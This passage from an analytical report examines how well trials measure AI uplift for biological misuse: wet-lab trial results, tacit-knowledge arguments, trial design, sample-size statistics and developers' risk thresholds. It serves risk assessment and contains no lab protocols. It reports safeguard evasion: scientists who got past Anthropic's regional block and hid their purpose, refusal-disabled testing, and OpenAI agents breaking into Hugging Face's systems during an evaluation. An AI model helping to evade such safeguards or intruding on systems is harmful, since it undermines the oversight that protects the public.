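Roughly half of those who began the task therefore could not have completed it on their last attempt, however skilled they were at laboratory work. This is strong evidence that a lack of laboratory practice was not the only cause of the poor results. It also fits what Hong and colleagues had seen in the chat logs, where models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. And it weakens the evidence from one of the 21 steps on which the model group was ahead, since that step counted requests for the correct materials.

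The 41% probably overestimates how everyone else would have done, because people who chose well may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory. If all 60 had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is a generous upper estimate, so correct advice at this one point could have turned the model group's small deficit into a lead of up to 14 points.

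Another 17 people made a workable choice and still failed. Some may have lacked skill, and others may have followed bad advice about a later step or run out of time. The recount doesn't separate these causes.

The figures in the table all come from the model group, so they can't show whether the models caused the wrong choices. Novices with only the internet might choose wrongly just as often. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison relies on the original coding. Answering the question would require the same notebook-based count for the internet group. If that group chose wrongly about as often, the models' bad advice did no more harm than ordinary searching, but the models also failed to improve novices' choices.

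Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the 2025 conversations, and that they handle low-quality prompts much better than the 2025 models did. Better handling of such prompts matters for novices, who often don't know which details to include. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

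Both claims are plausible, given how much models have improved on biology tests since mid-2025. But they are claims about advice, and better advice produces uplift only if people follow it and can carry it out. A comparison that starts from the older models' mistakes also tends to make newer models look better than they are, because it leaves out any question that only the newer models get wrong.

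No published wet-lab trial has yet given novices the models of 2026, so greater uplift in the laboratory remains a prediction. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues did not expect a large increase. Their median forecast was that 7% of the model group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after their first forecasts proved too high.

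### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks much easier argue that the main barriers are practical skill, equipment and materials, and that text can do little about them. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, an article for the newsletter Second Thoughts, accepts that a model speeds up research and planning. But she points out that biological materials spoil, instruments drift out of adjustment, and a person working in secret can't call a technician or ask a colleague why something looks wrong. She cites the Active Site trial as support and notes that its tasks cover only a small part of what a weapon would require.

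Her central argument is that help with one or two steps of a project hardly matters, because the other steps remain as difficult as before. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on which steps the model helps with. Help with every step raises the overall chance of success far more than help with one, as with the ten pieces of information in the second section. Raising the chance of success at each of the seven steps from 50% to 70% brings the overall chance to about 8%, ten times the original figure. In the trial, the model group did somewhat better on cell culture and virus production, both of which require hands-on work, so models may help with more than planning.

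Repeated attempts matter even more. If a person can try each step three times, and each try has an independent 50% chance of success, she passes a given step 87.5% of the time and all seven about 39% of the time. Olvera has a partial answer, since testing and starting again take time and materials and raise the risk of accidents. A person who fails because she lacks a skill may also keep failing. Still, a calculation that allows only one try per step makes the project look harder than it is.

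People who succeeded at one step were also more likely to succeed at another. In the internet group, 14 people completed the DNA task and nine produced the virus. If the two results were unrelated, we would expect fewer than two people to do both, but at least five did. Some novices were evidently much better at this work than others, so multiplying average success rates underestimates what the best of them can do.

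The historical case for tacit knowledge is stronger. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and on records of state and terrorist programmes. She argues that money and materials seldom produced the expected results, because the necessary know-how developed within teams and did not transfer well through documents. Secrecy made this worse by keeping scientists from sharing what they had learned.

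Her evidence concerns trained scientists in large programmes, who already had basic laboratory skills. It therefore supports the view that organized expertise is hard to build, but gives little indication of whether a beginner can learn a standard technique. It also predates chatbots, which, unlike documents, can answer follow-up questions.

SecureBio presses this distinction in its reply of October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers skills of very different difficulty, and that lumping them together makes the barrier look higher than it is. They estimate how long each kind takes to learn:

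| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't need it. They say ordinary laboratory skills are within reach, citing an estimated 131,500 US degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year.

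Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of them had teachers. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had none. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. That result supports SecureBio's view. The low success rates on the other two core tasks support Olvera's, although the recount shows that the DNA task was hard partly for reasons unrelated to manual skill.

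The virologists expected 30% of novices to complete the core sequence with the internet alone, more than four times the actual figure. People who do this work every day seem to underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. SecureBio's estimates may have the same problem, because they rest partly on its scientists' own experience in the lab.

SecureBio has the better argument about basic techniques. Inexperience is temporary, so a policy that relies on it would fail against anyone patient enough to practise. But the sceptics are more persuasive about complete projects, because the trial left out the stages where they expect an amateur to fail, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The two sides still disagree about whether the simplest dangerous project needs only basic skills, and nobody can test that openly.

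Language models may also affect the skills at the two ends of SecureBio's table differently. People can learn manual skills within weeks, but only through practice, which text can't replace. Learning to diagnose an unusual failure takes an expert years, but diagnosis is largely reasoning from evidence, and models already outscore most virologists on written questions of this kind. If that ability carries over to real experiments, models would help most with the skills that take longest to learn, and people who already have the manual skills would be best placed to use that help.

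### Whether experts would gain more

Both laboratory studies tested novices. No public trial has measured uplift for experts in a wet lab, but there are good reasons to think they could gain more. Experts can describe a problem precisely, recognize a wrong answer and carry out a right one. They may need only a missing piece of knowledge that a model can supply, whereas a novice would still face every other obstacle. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why trained researchers have worked successfully with AI systems while the novices in their study gained so little.

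The written trials give this idea only mixed support. GPT-4 helped biologists more than students, though the biologists had a more compliant version. In Esvelt's experiment, the biologists mostly accepted a model's early mistakes. A biologist may not catch an error outside her own speciality.

If experts do gain first, a government that waits for a positive result from trials with novices would get its warning late. By the time a beginner can complete a difficult procedure with a chatbot, people with partial training may have spent months or years using similar models to overcome specific obstacles.

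The historical record also points to trained people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Members with scientific training worked on the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Its biological attacks failed, which shows that training alone is not enough and suggests that trained people might benefit from better advice.

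The best argument for continuing to study novices is that there are many more of them than experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to. We would then expect 100 such people among 100 million novices and 0.1 among 100,000 experts. An expert would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to contribute equally to the risk. That is plausible if almost every novice fails, but novices' share of the risk could grow quickly as models improve. Experts also have less room for improvement on tasks they can already do.

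The most informative participants may therefore be people between the two groups, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience. They far outnumber specialists and already have the manual skills that Active Site's participants spent weeks acquiring. METR urges researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the research is new. The size of the uplift for people with laboratory experience is still unknown.

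## How to design a fair comparison

Design choices can raise or lower the uplift a trial measures, whether the participants are biology graduates or complete beginners. Some of the resulting biases are mistakes, as when graders can tell which plans a chatbot helped to write. Others arise because the trial measures something other than what readers have in mind. For example, a trial that switches off a model's refusals shows how much the model could help someone who got past its safeguards. The result misleads only readers who assume it describes the public product.

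### Search without AI is disappearing

Most uplift studies give the control group the web without language models, but few people now search that way. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent the same 12,000 queries, sampled from real searches, to Google in 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, Google answered 42% of the queries with an AI summary in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The number of countries where the summaries appeared rose from 7 to 229. Because the queries were identical, the increase must come from changes at Google.

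Actuarial Review's *The Rise (and Perils) of AI Summaries in Search Engine Results* cites a weekly count by the company Advanced Web Ranking, which found AI summaries on 12.4% of searches in July 2024 and 60.2% on 5 January 2026. The two sources give very different figures for 2024, probably because they tested different queries, but both now report summaries on most searches.

How often a control group would see AI summaries in its search results depends on what its members type. In the 2025 data, Aral and colleagues found AI summaries for 60% of questions, 37% of statements and 12% of searches for a particular website. Novices who are stuck usually ask questions, so they would see many summaries.

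How often AI summaries appear in searches on sensitive subjects also depends on the search company's policy. Google showed them for 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025, so an average over all topics is a poor guide to hazardous ones. Researchers should run their study's queries beforehand and report how often summaries appear. They should also name the country, since people in France and China got no summaries in 2025.

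*STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition by Paskov, Byun and colleagues in which uplift studies compare a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". This definition specified a single comparator when search returned only a list of links. Now that status quo tools include AI, a researcher has to choose between comparing the model with those tools and comparing it with search without AI.

### Three ways to choose a comparator

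Researchers usually block the AI summaries in search results, as Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues did. This isolates what language models add to search without summaries, but it overstates what a new chatbot adds to the tools people already have. Leaving the summaries on understates the effect of language models, because the control group gets some of the same help. It also changes how people search. According to a Pew analysis that Aral and colleagues cite, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when they saw a summary and 15% when they did not.

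Blocking AI use also affects who takes part, as METR found in its trials with software developers. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower. METR began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded that the new data were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The refusals probably made the measured speedup too small, because developers who expected to gain the most from AI stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

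A misuse trial could lose its best chatbot users, because anyone who signs up might be put in the control group and spend weeks without a chatbot. Losing them would make the uplift look smaller. But if the people who do join have got out of the habit of searching and reading, the control group will do badly and the uplift will look large. Some of that uplift would be real for an attacker with the same habits, though a patient attacker could relearn how to search.

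Another option is to set the no-AI baseline once and compare every new model with it. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, proposes estimating how long a task would have taken a person without AI in 2022, then timing someone who does it with the latest model. Its example is a simple JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken 80 hours. With 50 tasks that each take about an hour with AI, the post estimates that testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field.

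The method saves time because nobody has to do the 80 hours of work, but it also makes the baseline a guess. Virologists guessed that 30% of novices would complete Active Site's core sequence with the internet alone, but only 6.6% did. If a model had raised that rate by 20 percentage points, to 26.6%, a comparison with the virologists' guess would have wrongly suggested that the model made novices slightly less likely to succeed.

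Reusing a measured baseline, such as that 6.6%, would be safer, but that figure rests on five successes among 76 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. Next year's participants might also be more able or have better instructors, and without random assignment nobody could separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the model.

The remaining option is to compare a new model with an older one. METR piloted this method in a research note, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them all the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Participants had eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved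 in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, so people have less reason to refuse or give up early. The pilot used a single programming task, and METR describes its notes as unpolished. It is therefore better evidence that the method is practical than that Fable 5 makes research 1.8 times as fast.

Comparing two models with each other can't show how much either adds to search. If they perform equally well, they may both be useless or both be dangerous. In principle, a researcher could multiply the results of two trials, one comparing an older model with search and the other comparing a newer model with the older one. If the older model triples the success rate of search and the newer model doubles the older model's rate, the newer model's rate is six times that of search. But the errors also multiply, and the calculation fails if the two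 trials used different people or tasks.

A company deciding whether to release a model would ideally compare three groups, one using the new model, one using the previous model and one using search as it currently exists. If the company can run only two groups, comparing the new model with the previous one is more urgent, provided that somebody repeats the comparison with search from time to time to track the total uplift over search.

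### Participants and their training

The choice of participants can hide uplift if the task is too easy or too hard for them. The routine procedure at Los Alamos was easy enough to leave the model little room to help, while Active Site's core sequence was too hard for almost everyone. Uplift is easiest to detect between these extremes, so a pilot should first measure how often the control group succeeds.

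Volunteers also differ from the people the study is meant to represent. Someone who wants to cause harm may persist for months, while a student paid by the hour may not. Persistence helps with both a search engine and a chatbot, so it is hard to say whether using volunteers overstates or understates the uplift.

Training participants to use a model is part of *elicitation*, which means getting the best help the model can give. Too little training makes the uplift look small. Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, notes in *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (2026), a personal post on METR's site, that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that outsiders may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial that ends before then measures how much the model helps people who are still learning to use it.

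Researchers can also help participants too much. If they hand out prompts perfected on the study's own tasks, they measure their own skill along with the model's. It would be better to train participants on unrelated tasks until they stop improving, and to give the control group equal practice in searching. Hong and colleagues taught everyone to use chatbots before assigning them to groups, so the teaching could not favour one group, but four hours was probably too short for people to become skilled.

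### Refusals, the number of models and time

Refusals lower the uplift that a trial measures. STREAM warns that reporting only results with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

A developer that can test only one version of a model should test it with refusals switched off, because there is no way to tell from a refusal how much the model would otherwise have helped. The developer can measure how often the finished product refuses in a separate test.

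The number of models offered also affects the result. Real users can switch between chatbots and use one to check another, so a trial with a single model may underestimate what they could do. A trial with several models is more realistic, but researchers learn little about any one model. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, according to Righetti. Adding new models as they come out keeps a trial current, but it gives people who start late better help than people who start early. A developer deciding about one release should test only that model, while a government assessing overall risk should offer several.

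Time limits can bias the result in either direction. On written tasks, a short limit usually favours the model, because the control group runs out of time to read. In Anthropic's virology trials, the control group scored higher when it had four days instead of two. In a laboratory, a short limit may hide a benefit, because people with a model may get further than the control group but still not finish.

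Researchers can record progress throughout a study so that the comparison doesn't depend on one deadline. Zhang and colleagues collected an answer every half hour, and METR's note on Fable 5 compared how long each group took to reach the same standard. A speedup is easier to apply to someone with no deadline than a difference in scores after eight hours.

### Tasks, grading and the main outcome

Realistic hazardous projects are too dangerous to test, so researchers use harmless substitutes or split the work into separate parts. If the substitute is a standard procedure that people have described many times, the test probably exaggerates what a model adds. If the work is split, neither the model group nor the search group has to connect the parts, and that step might be where a model helps most or where its mistakes do the most damage.

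Participants should not choose their own tasks. In the developer trial, some people told METR (2026) that they attempted different kinds of work when they had AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. People who do this pick tasks that suit the AI, so the measured benefit won't apply to the rest of their work. Assigning the tasks removes this problem, but the result may then apply only to those tasks.

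Graders can favour plans written with a model's help even when they don't know which plans those are, because they may mistake long, fluent writing for competence. They are less likely to misjudge physical results than written plans.

Automatic grading can also overstate how useful a result is. A study in METR's *Notes* looked at AI-written solutions to programming problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests would not have been good enough for the software's maintainers. In biology, a program that grades a protocol by checking for the right keywords could likewise overstate its usefulness.

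The choice of main outcome can hide or exaggerate a model's help. A study that counts only finished projects may have too few successes to detect real help, while one that counts every small step can make a model appear useful for getting people to begin work they will never complete. Amazon's rule, which required a model to help with both writing and revising a plan, shows how a strict definition can produce a finding of no material uplift.

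Researchers should name one main outcome before they see the data and report the others as secondary. The best choice is an outcome that some of the control group will achieve and that an attacker would need to achieve.

### How many people a trial needs

Once researchers know roughly how often the control group will succeed, they can calculate how many people they need. The usual approximation is:

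**n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p2 − p1)²**

Here n is the number of people in each group, p1 is the success rate with the comparator, and p2 is the success rate with the model. The value of z_a depends on the false-positive rate the test allows, and z_b depends on the statistical power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_a is 1.645. For 80% power, z_b is 0.842.

Suppose the control group's true success rate is 6.6%, as in Active Site's internet group, and a model raises it to 20%. The first part of the formula is (1.645 + 0.842)², or about 6.18. The part in square brackets is 0.0616 + 0.16, or 0.2216. The difference between the two rates is 0.134, and its square is about 0.018. The required sample is therefore 6.18 × 0.2216 ÷ 0.018, or about 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Active Site's groups.

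The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. The formula is only approximate when successes are this rare.

| Success rate with the model | Ratio to the 6.6% baseline | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | about 810 |
| 13.2% | 2 | about 250 |
| 20% | 3 | about 76 |
| 30% | 4.5 | about 31 |

A trial of this size could reliably detect only a tripling of the success rate. If models had truly doubled it, the trial would have had about a 39% chance of finding a significant improvement.

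A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, therefore does not prove that there is no effect. A null result would occur 61% of the time if a doubling were real and 95% of the time if there were no effect. If the two seemed equally likely before the trial, a null result would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 0.61 ÷ (0.61 + 0.95), or 39%. The same calculation for a rise to 20% lowers its probability from 50% to 17%. A null result would thus be good evidence against a tripling but weak evidence against a doubling.

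Using an easier task does not let a study detect smaller differences. Active Site's cell culture task had a baseline success rate of 55.3%, and at that rate a study with 76 people per group can reliably detect only rises of about 19 points or more. The model group led by 13.6 points, so it isn't surprising that the result was not statistically significant.

Help of the same strength tends to produce a bigger difference in success rates when the baseline is in the middle of the range. A model that doubles the odds of success would raise a 6.6% baseline to about 12%, and a trial would need about 315 people per group to detect the increase. The same model would raise a 50% baseline to 67%, which a trial could detect with about 105 people per group.

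Stricter statistical standards require larger trials. To detect a doubling from 6.6% with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues want and a two-sided significance level of 0.005, a trial would need about 800 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. No wet-lab study has been nearly that large.

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe should state before the trial the largest uplift it would accept, such as 5 points. It should then claim that the uplift is below this limit only if the whole confidence interval is. By that standard, Active Site's trial could not have ruled out a 5-point uplift on the core sequence, because the interval extended to 6.9 points. Running a small trial doesn't make this standard easier to meet, whereas a test for "no significant difference" is easiest to pass with very few participants.

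Even a large trial covers only one set of people and tasks. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a LessWrong reanalysis of METR's first developer trial, assumed that the effect of AI varies as much between trials as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, the results of repeated trials could range from −55% to +193%, which includes both large speedups and large slowdowns. The amount of variation was borrowed from those fields rather than measured, but the range is a good reason to repeat a surprising trial before basing policy on it.

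### Fitting trials to release schedules

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a trial is not always more expensive than a benchmark. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but he points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which makes them worse value for money.

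Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, including time spent designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. He expects later trials to be quicker. The trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each, but he says most of the costs are fixed. If so, each additional participant would cost less than that average.

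Trials are also too slow for release decisions. The laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, while AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Outside evaluators also get little time. For example, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, though these were about AI research, not biology.

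Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies would still run on every model. If novices' laboratory results improved along with benchmark scores, the scores would be a reasonable guide until the next trial. Otherwise, evaluators would give the scores less weight. He also suggests that when evidence is needed constantly, a trial could keep recruiting new participants as new models come out.

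Ideally, each new trial would also include the model tested in the previous trial. Otherwise, researchers would have to compare uplift between two trials with different participants. Even if the participants were similar, detecting a change in uplift would take about twice as many people per group as detecting uplift of the same size in a single trial, because each trial's result has its own random error.

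The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that hosts its own model can strengthen the safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, and Righetti thinks a few months of extra risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the trial would have to come before the release.

Righetti also recommends registering forecasts before a trial begins. People tend to call a result obvious once they know it, and written forecasts show whether the result should change anyone's mind. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk after Active Site's result because it surprised them. Forecasts would be more useful if decision-makers also wrote down what they would do after each possible result. Righetti advises companies to build safeguards before an alarming result arrives, since these can take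 months to develop.

### What a study should disclose

Readers can correct for a bias only if they know about it. STREAM, developed with advice from 23 experts, lists 28 things that a company should report about a chemical or biological benchmark. For each item, a report gets 1 point, half a point or none. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so an honest account of a bad evaluation could get full marks.

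STREAM does not present its standard as sufficient for uplift studies, but many of the items apply to them directly. A company should name the exact model version, say which safeguards were active, describe the human comparison group and give a measure of uncertainty. If people graded the answers, it should report how well the graders agreed. It should also explain what kind of attacker the test concerns. For this requirement, STREAM cites 2025 guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

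STREAM's most valuable requirement is that companies report which results would count as evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability, while a higher score only calls for further testing. This makes sense for an easy test, because a dangerous model should pass it but a harmless one might too. In small uplift trials, however, a clear positive result is stronger evidence than a null one.

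STREAM also calls for reporting how much time the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the conclusions. Both details would have helped readers judge OpenAI's footnote on total accuracy and Amazon's brief account of its retest.

Some details can be dangerous to publish, so STREAM lets companies leave out sensitive material if they show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then makes a statement about it in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three company reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with such outside organizations. For these developers, secrecy is a poor reason to leave out harmless facts such as the number of participants.

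### When the model does the task itself

All of these designs assume that a person does the work and a model helps. Agents are weakening that assumption in fields where a computer can do the whole task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The October results varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they concern AI research rather than hazardous tasks.

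If an agent can finish a task alone, a trial with novices mostly measures whether they ask for the right thing and then let the agent work. Researchers can still calculate uplift, but the result no longer describes an improvement in the novices' ability. The July 2026 event that OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident began as a cyber evaluation, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Comparing those agents with a novice using a search engine would not be useful, because no novice was involved.

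For such tasks, it is more useful to measure how often the agent succeeds alone, how much human help it needs and what it costs. The natural comparison is then with a skilled person hired to do the same job.

Cost matters because a user can often get more from agents by paying for more computing. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of computing a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A trial that gives each participant an ordinary chatbot subscription therefore measures what a person with little money could do. Agents also make time harder to measure, since one person can run several at once. Becker and colleagues found that their records of time spent on each task were unreliable for developers who did this.

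Evaluators can test only part of the work in biology without human participants. An agent can search the literature, design a DNA sequence and write the code to check it, but a person still has to handle the materials and notice when something looks wrong. For that hands-on work, a randomized comparison between people with a model and people with a search engine is still the right test.

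## From measured uplift to a judgement of risk

Even if a perfect trial showed that a model doubles the share of novices who finish a laboratory task, a government would not know whether to expect one extra death a century or thousands a year. The number also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how likely they were to succeed without the model, what they must do besides the tested task, and how much damage a success would cause.

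### From a success rate to expected harm

These quantities fit into one formula:

**Added harm per year = (N₁ × p₁ × H₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × H₀)**

N is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds from beginning to end, and H is the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 stands for a world with the model and 0 for a world with the comparator. An uplift trial estimates the change in p, usually for only part of the project. The table uses invented numbers to show what such a trial can miss.

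| What the model changes | People who try each year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| Doubles the chance of success | 20 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 400 |
| Also attracts half as many people again | 30 | 0.2% | 10,000 | 600 |
| Also doubles the deaths per success | 30 | 0.2% | 20,000 | 1,200 |

Doubling the chance of success alone adds 200 expected deaths a year, while all three changes together add 1,000. The other two changes are plausible. More people may start a project if it is easier, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, thinks models may let experts cause more destruction than before.

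These totals are averages over many years. In the first row, an attack succeeds about once in 50 years, and doubling the chance of success makes that once in 25 years. Someone counting attacks could take decades to notice the difference.

The real values are very uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack requires. If one person in a million were willing to carry one out, we would expect 0.03 willing people in a group that size. We have little historical evidence to check such guesses against. According to Transformer, the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

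### Seven steps in a row

No trial has measured p for a complete project, so people estimate it by multiplying the chances of the separate steps. The table uses the example from Olvera, seven steps with a 50% chance each, to show two ways a model might help.

| Help from the model | Calculation | Chance of completing all seven | Multiple of the original chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5⁷ | 0.8% | 1 |
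| Raises two steps to 80% | 0.8² × 0.5⁵ | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| Raises all seven steps to 60% | 0.6⁷ | 2.8% | 3.6 |

In this example, a little help with every step raises the overall chance of success more than a lot of help with two steps, and it is harder to detect. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, a trial of a single step would need about 300 people per group to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. A typical trial would therefore miss each of the seven effects, although together they can more than triple the overall chance of success.

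The overall chance stays low in all three rows, as Olvera argues. But expected harm is proportional to p, so multiplying a small chance by 3.6 also multiplies the expected harm by 3.6. The difficulty of the other steps doesn't cancel this effect unless one of them is impossible. Raising two steps from 50% to 80% multiplies the overall chance by about 2.6, whether the other five steps have a 50% chance each or a 10% chance each.

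All these calculations assume that the steps are independent, but in Active Site's trial, people who succeeded at one step were more likely to succeed at another. Suppose half of those who try have an 80% chance at every step and the other half have a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but about 10.5% of people would complete all seven, which is 13 times the original figure, and nearly all of them would come from the first half.

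People can also retry a failed step. With three independent tries at each step, the chance of finishing rises to about 39% (see the section on laboratory studies). If a person also learns from each failure, so that the chance of success at a step is 50% on the first try, 60% on the second and 70% on the third, the chance of finishing rises to about 65%.

A failed try could, however, end the project, for example through an accident or discovery. If each failure had a 10% chance of doing so, a person with three independent tries per step would finish about 26% of the time instead of 39%. The same seven steps at 50% can thus give anything from under 1% to 65%, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured for a real attack. The arithmetic shows which assumptions matter, but the 0.8% figure alone is not a good reason to think the risk is low.

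Estimates also depend on the steps that studies leave out. Peppin and colleagues describe a chain of steps from a harmful intention and an idea, through design and the production of living material, to testing and release. Trials have mainly covered the middle steps. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, no public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make real pathogens, or help them keep up production long enough to build a weapon.

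Sceptics may be right that amateurs will fail at these stages, but some of the untested work is planning and logistics, which chatbots do fairly well. The researcher David Manheim told Transformer that Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo killed fewer people because the group had not worked out how or where to release its nerve gas. Assuming that a model adds nothing at the untested steps is as much a guess as assuming that it helps with all of them.

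### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Real cases give some evidence about who tries to use chatbots in planning attacks. In January 2025, a man blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT's answers had contained information already publicly available on the internet. After a bombing at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, US investigators said the suspect had asked an AI chatbot questions.

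Both cases show that attackers use chatbots, but not that the chatbots gave them uplift. People were building bombs long before language models existed, and nobody knows what these two men would have done with only a search engine. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule out uplift, because a chatbot can also give uplift with public facts. To measure the effect, an investigator would have to find out what the suspect could have learned without the chatbot in the time he was willing to spend.

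The biological cases came later and are less clear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biological work that could have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the scientists had evaded a block on users in their region and hidden the purpose of their research. Anthropic did not name them or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they intended.

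That uncertainty is hard to remove. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told the Times that nobody announces a plan to build a weapon "in a comic book kind of way". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* explains that research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. A scientist in a blocked region would also have an innocent reason to hide her location, although hiding the purpose of the work is more suspicious.

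All five cases involved scientists, while most uplift trials have tested novices. Trained people may have more use for a chatbot, or companies' monitoring may detect an advanced project more easily than a beginner's vague questions. The cases don't show how many people tried, and they have no comparator.

### How developers word their thresholds

Nobody can calculate the added harm with any confidence, so the leading developers have written capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger protection. The table paraphrases the current wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind.

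| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. | The model replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team can develop and use a novel weapon without recruiting one. | Lower: none named. Higher: a world with only the best AI models of 2023, given as an example. |
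| OpenAI | *High:* the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. | *Critical:* the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. | High: tools available in 2021. Critical: none named. |
| Google | *Tracked:* uplift for people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm. | *Critical:* uplift for the same people leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. | A world without generative AI. |

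Google's wording is the closest to the formula for added harm. To apply it literally, Google would need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly ask what a model enables someone to do, which is easier to test but leaves out the number of attackers. The second route to OpenAI's Critical level doesn't concern uplift, because no person takes part.

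None of the thresholds contains a success rate or a ratio, so whether a model has crossed one depends on how the company interprets words such as "significantly" and "meaningful". Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide this. Amazon's criteria for material uplift were too strict in some respects, but an outsider could check whether a result met them.

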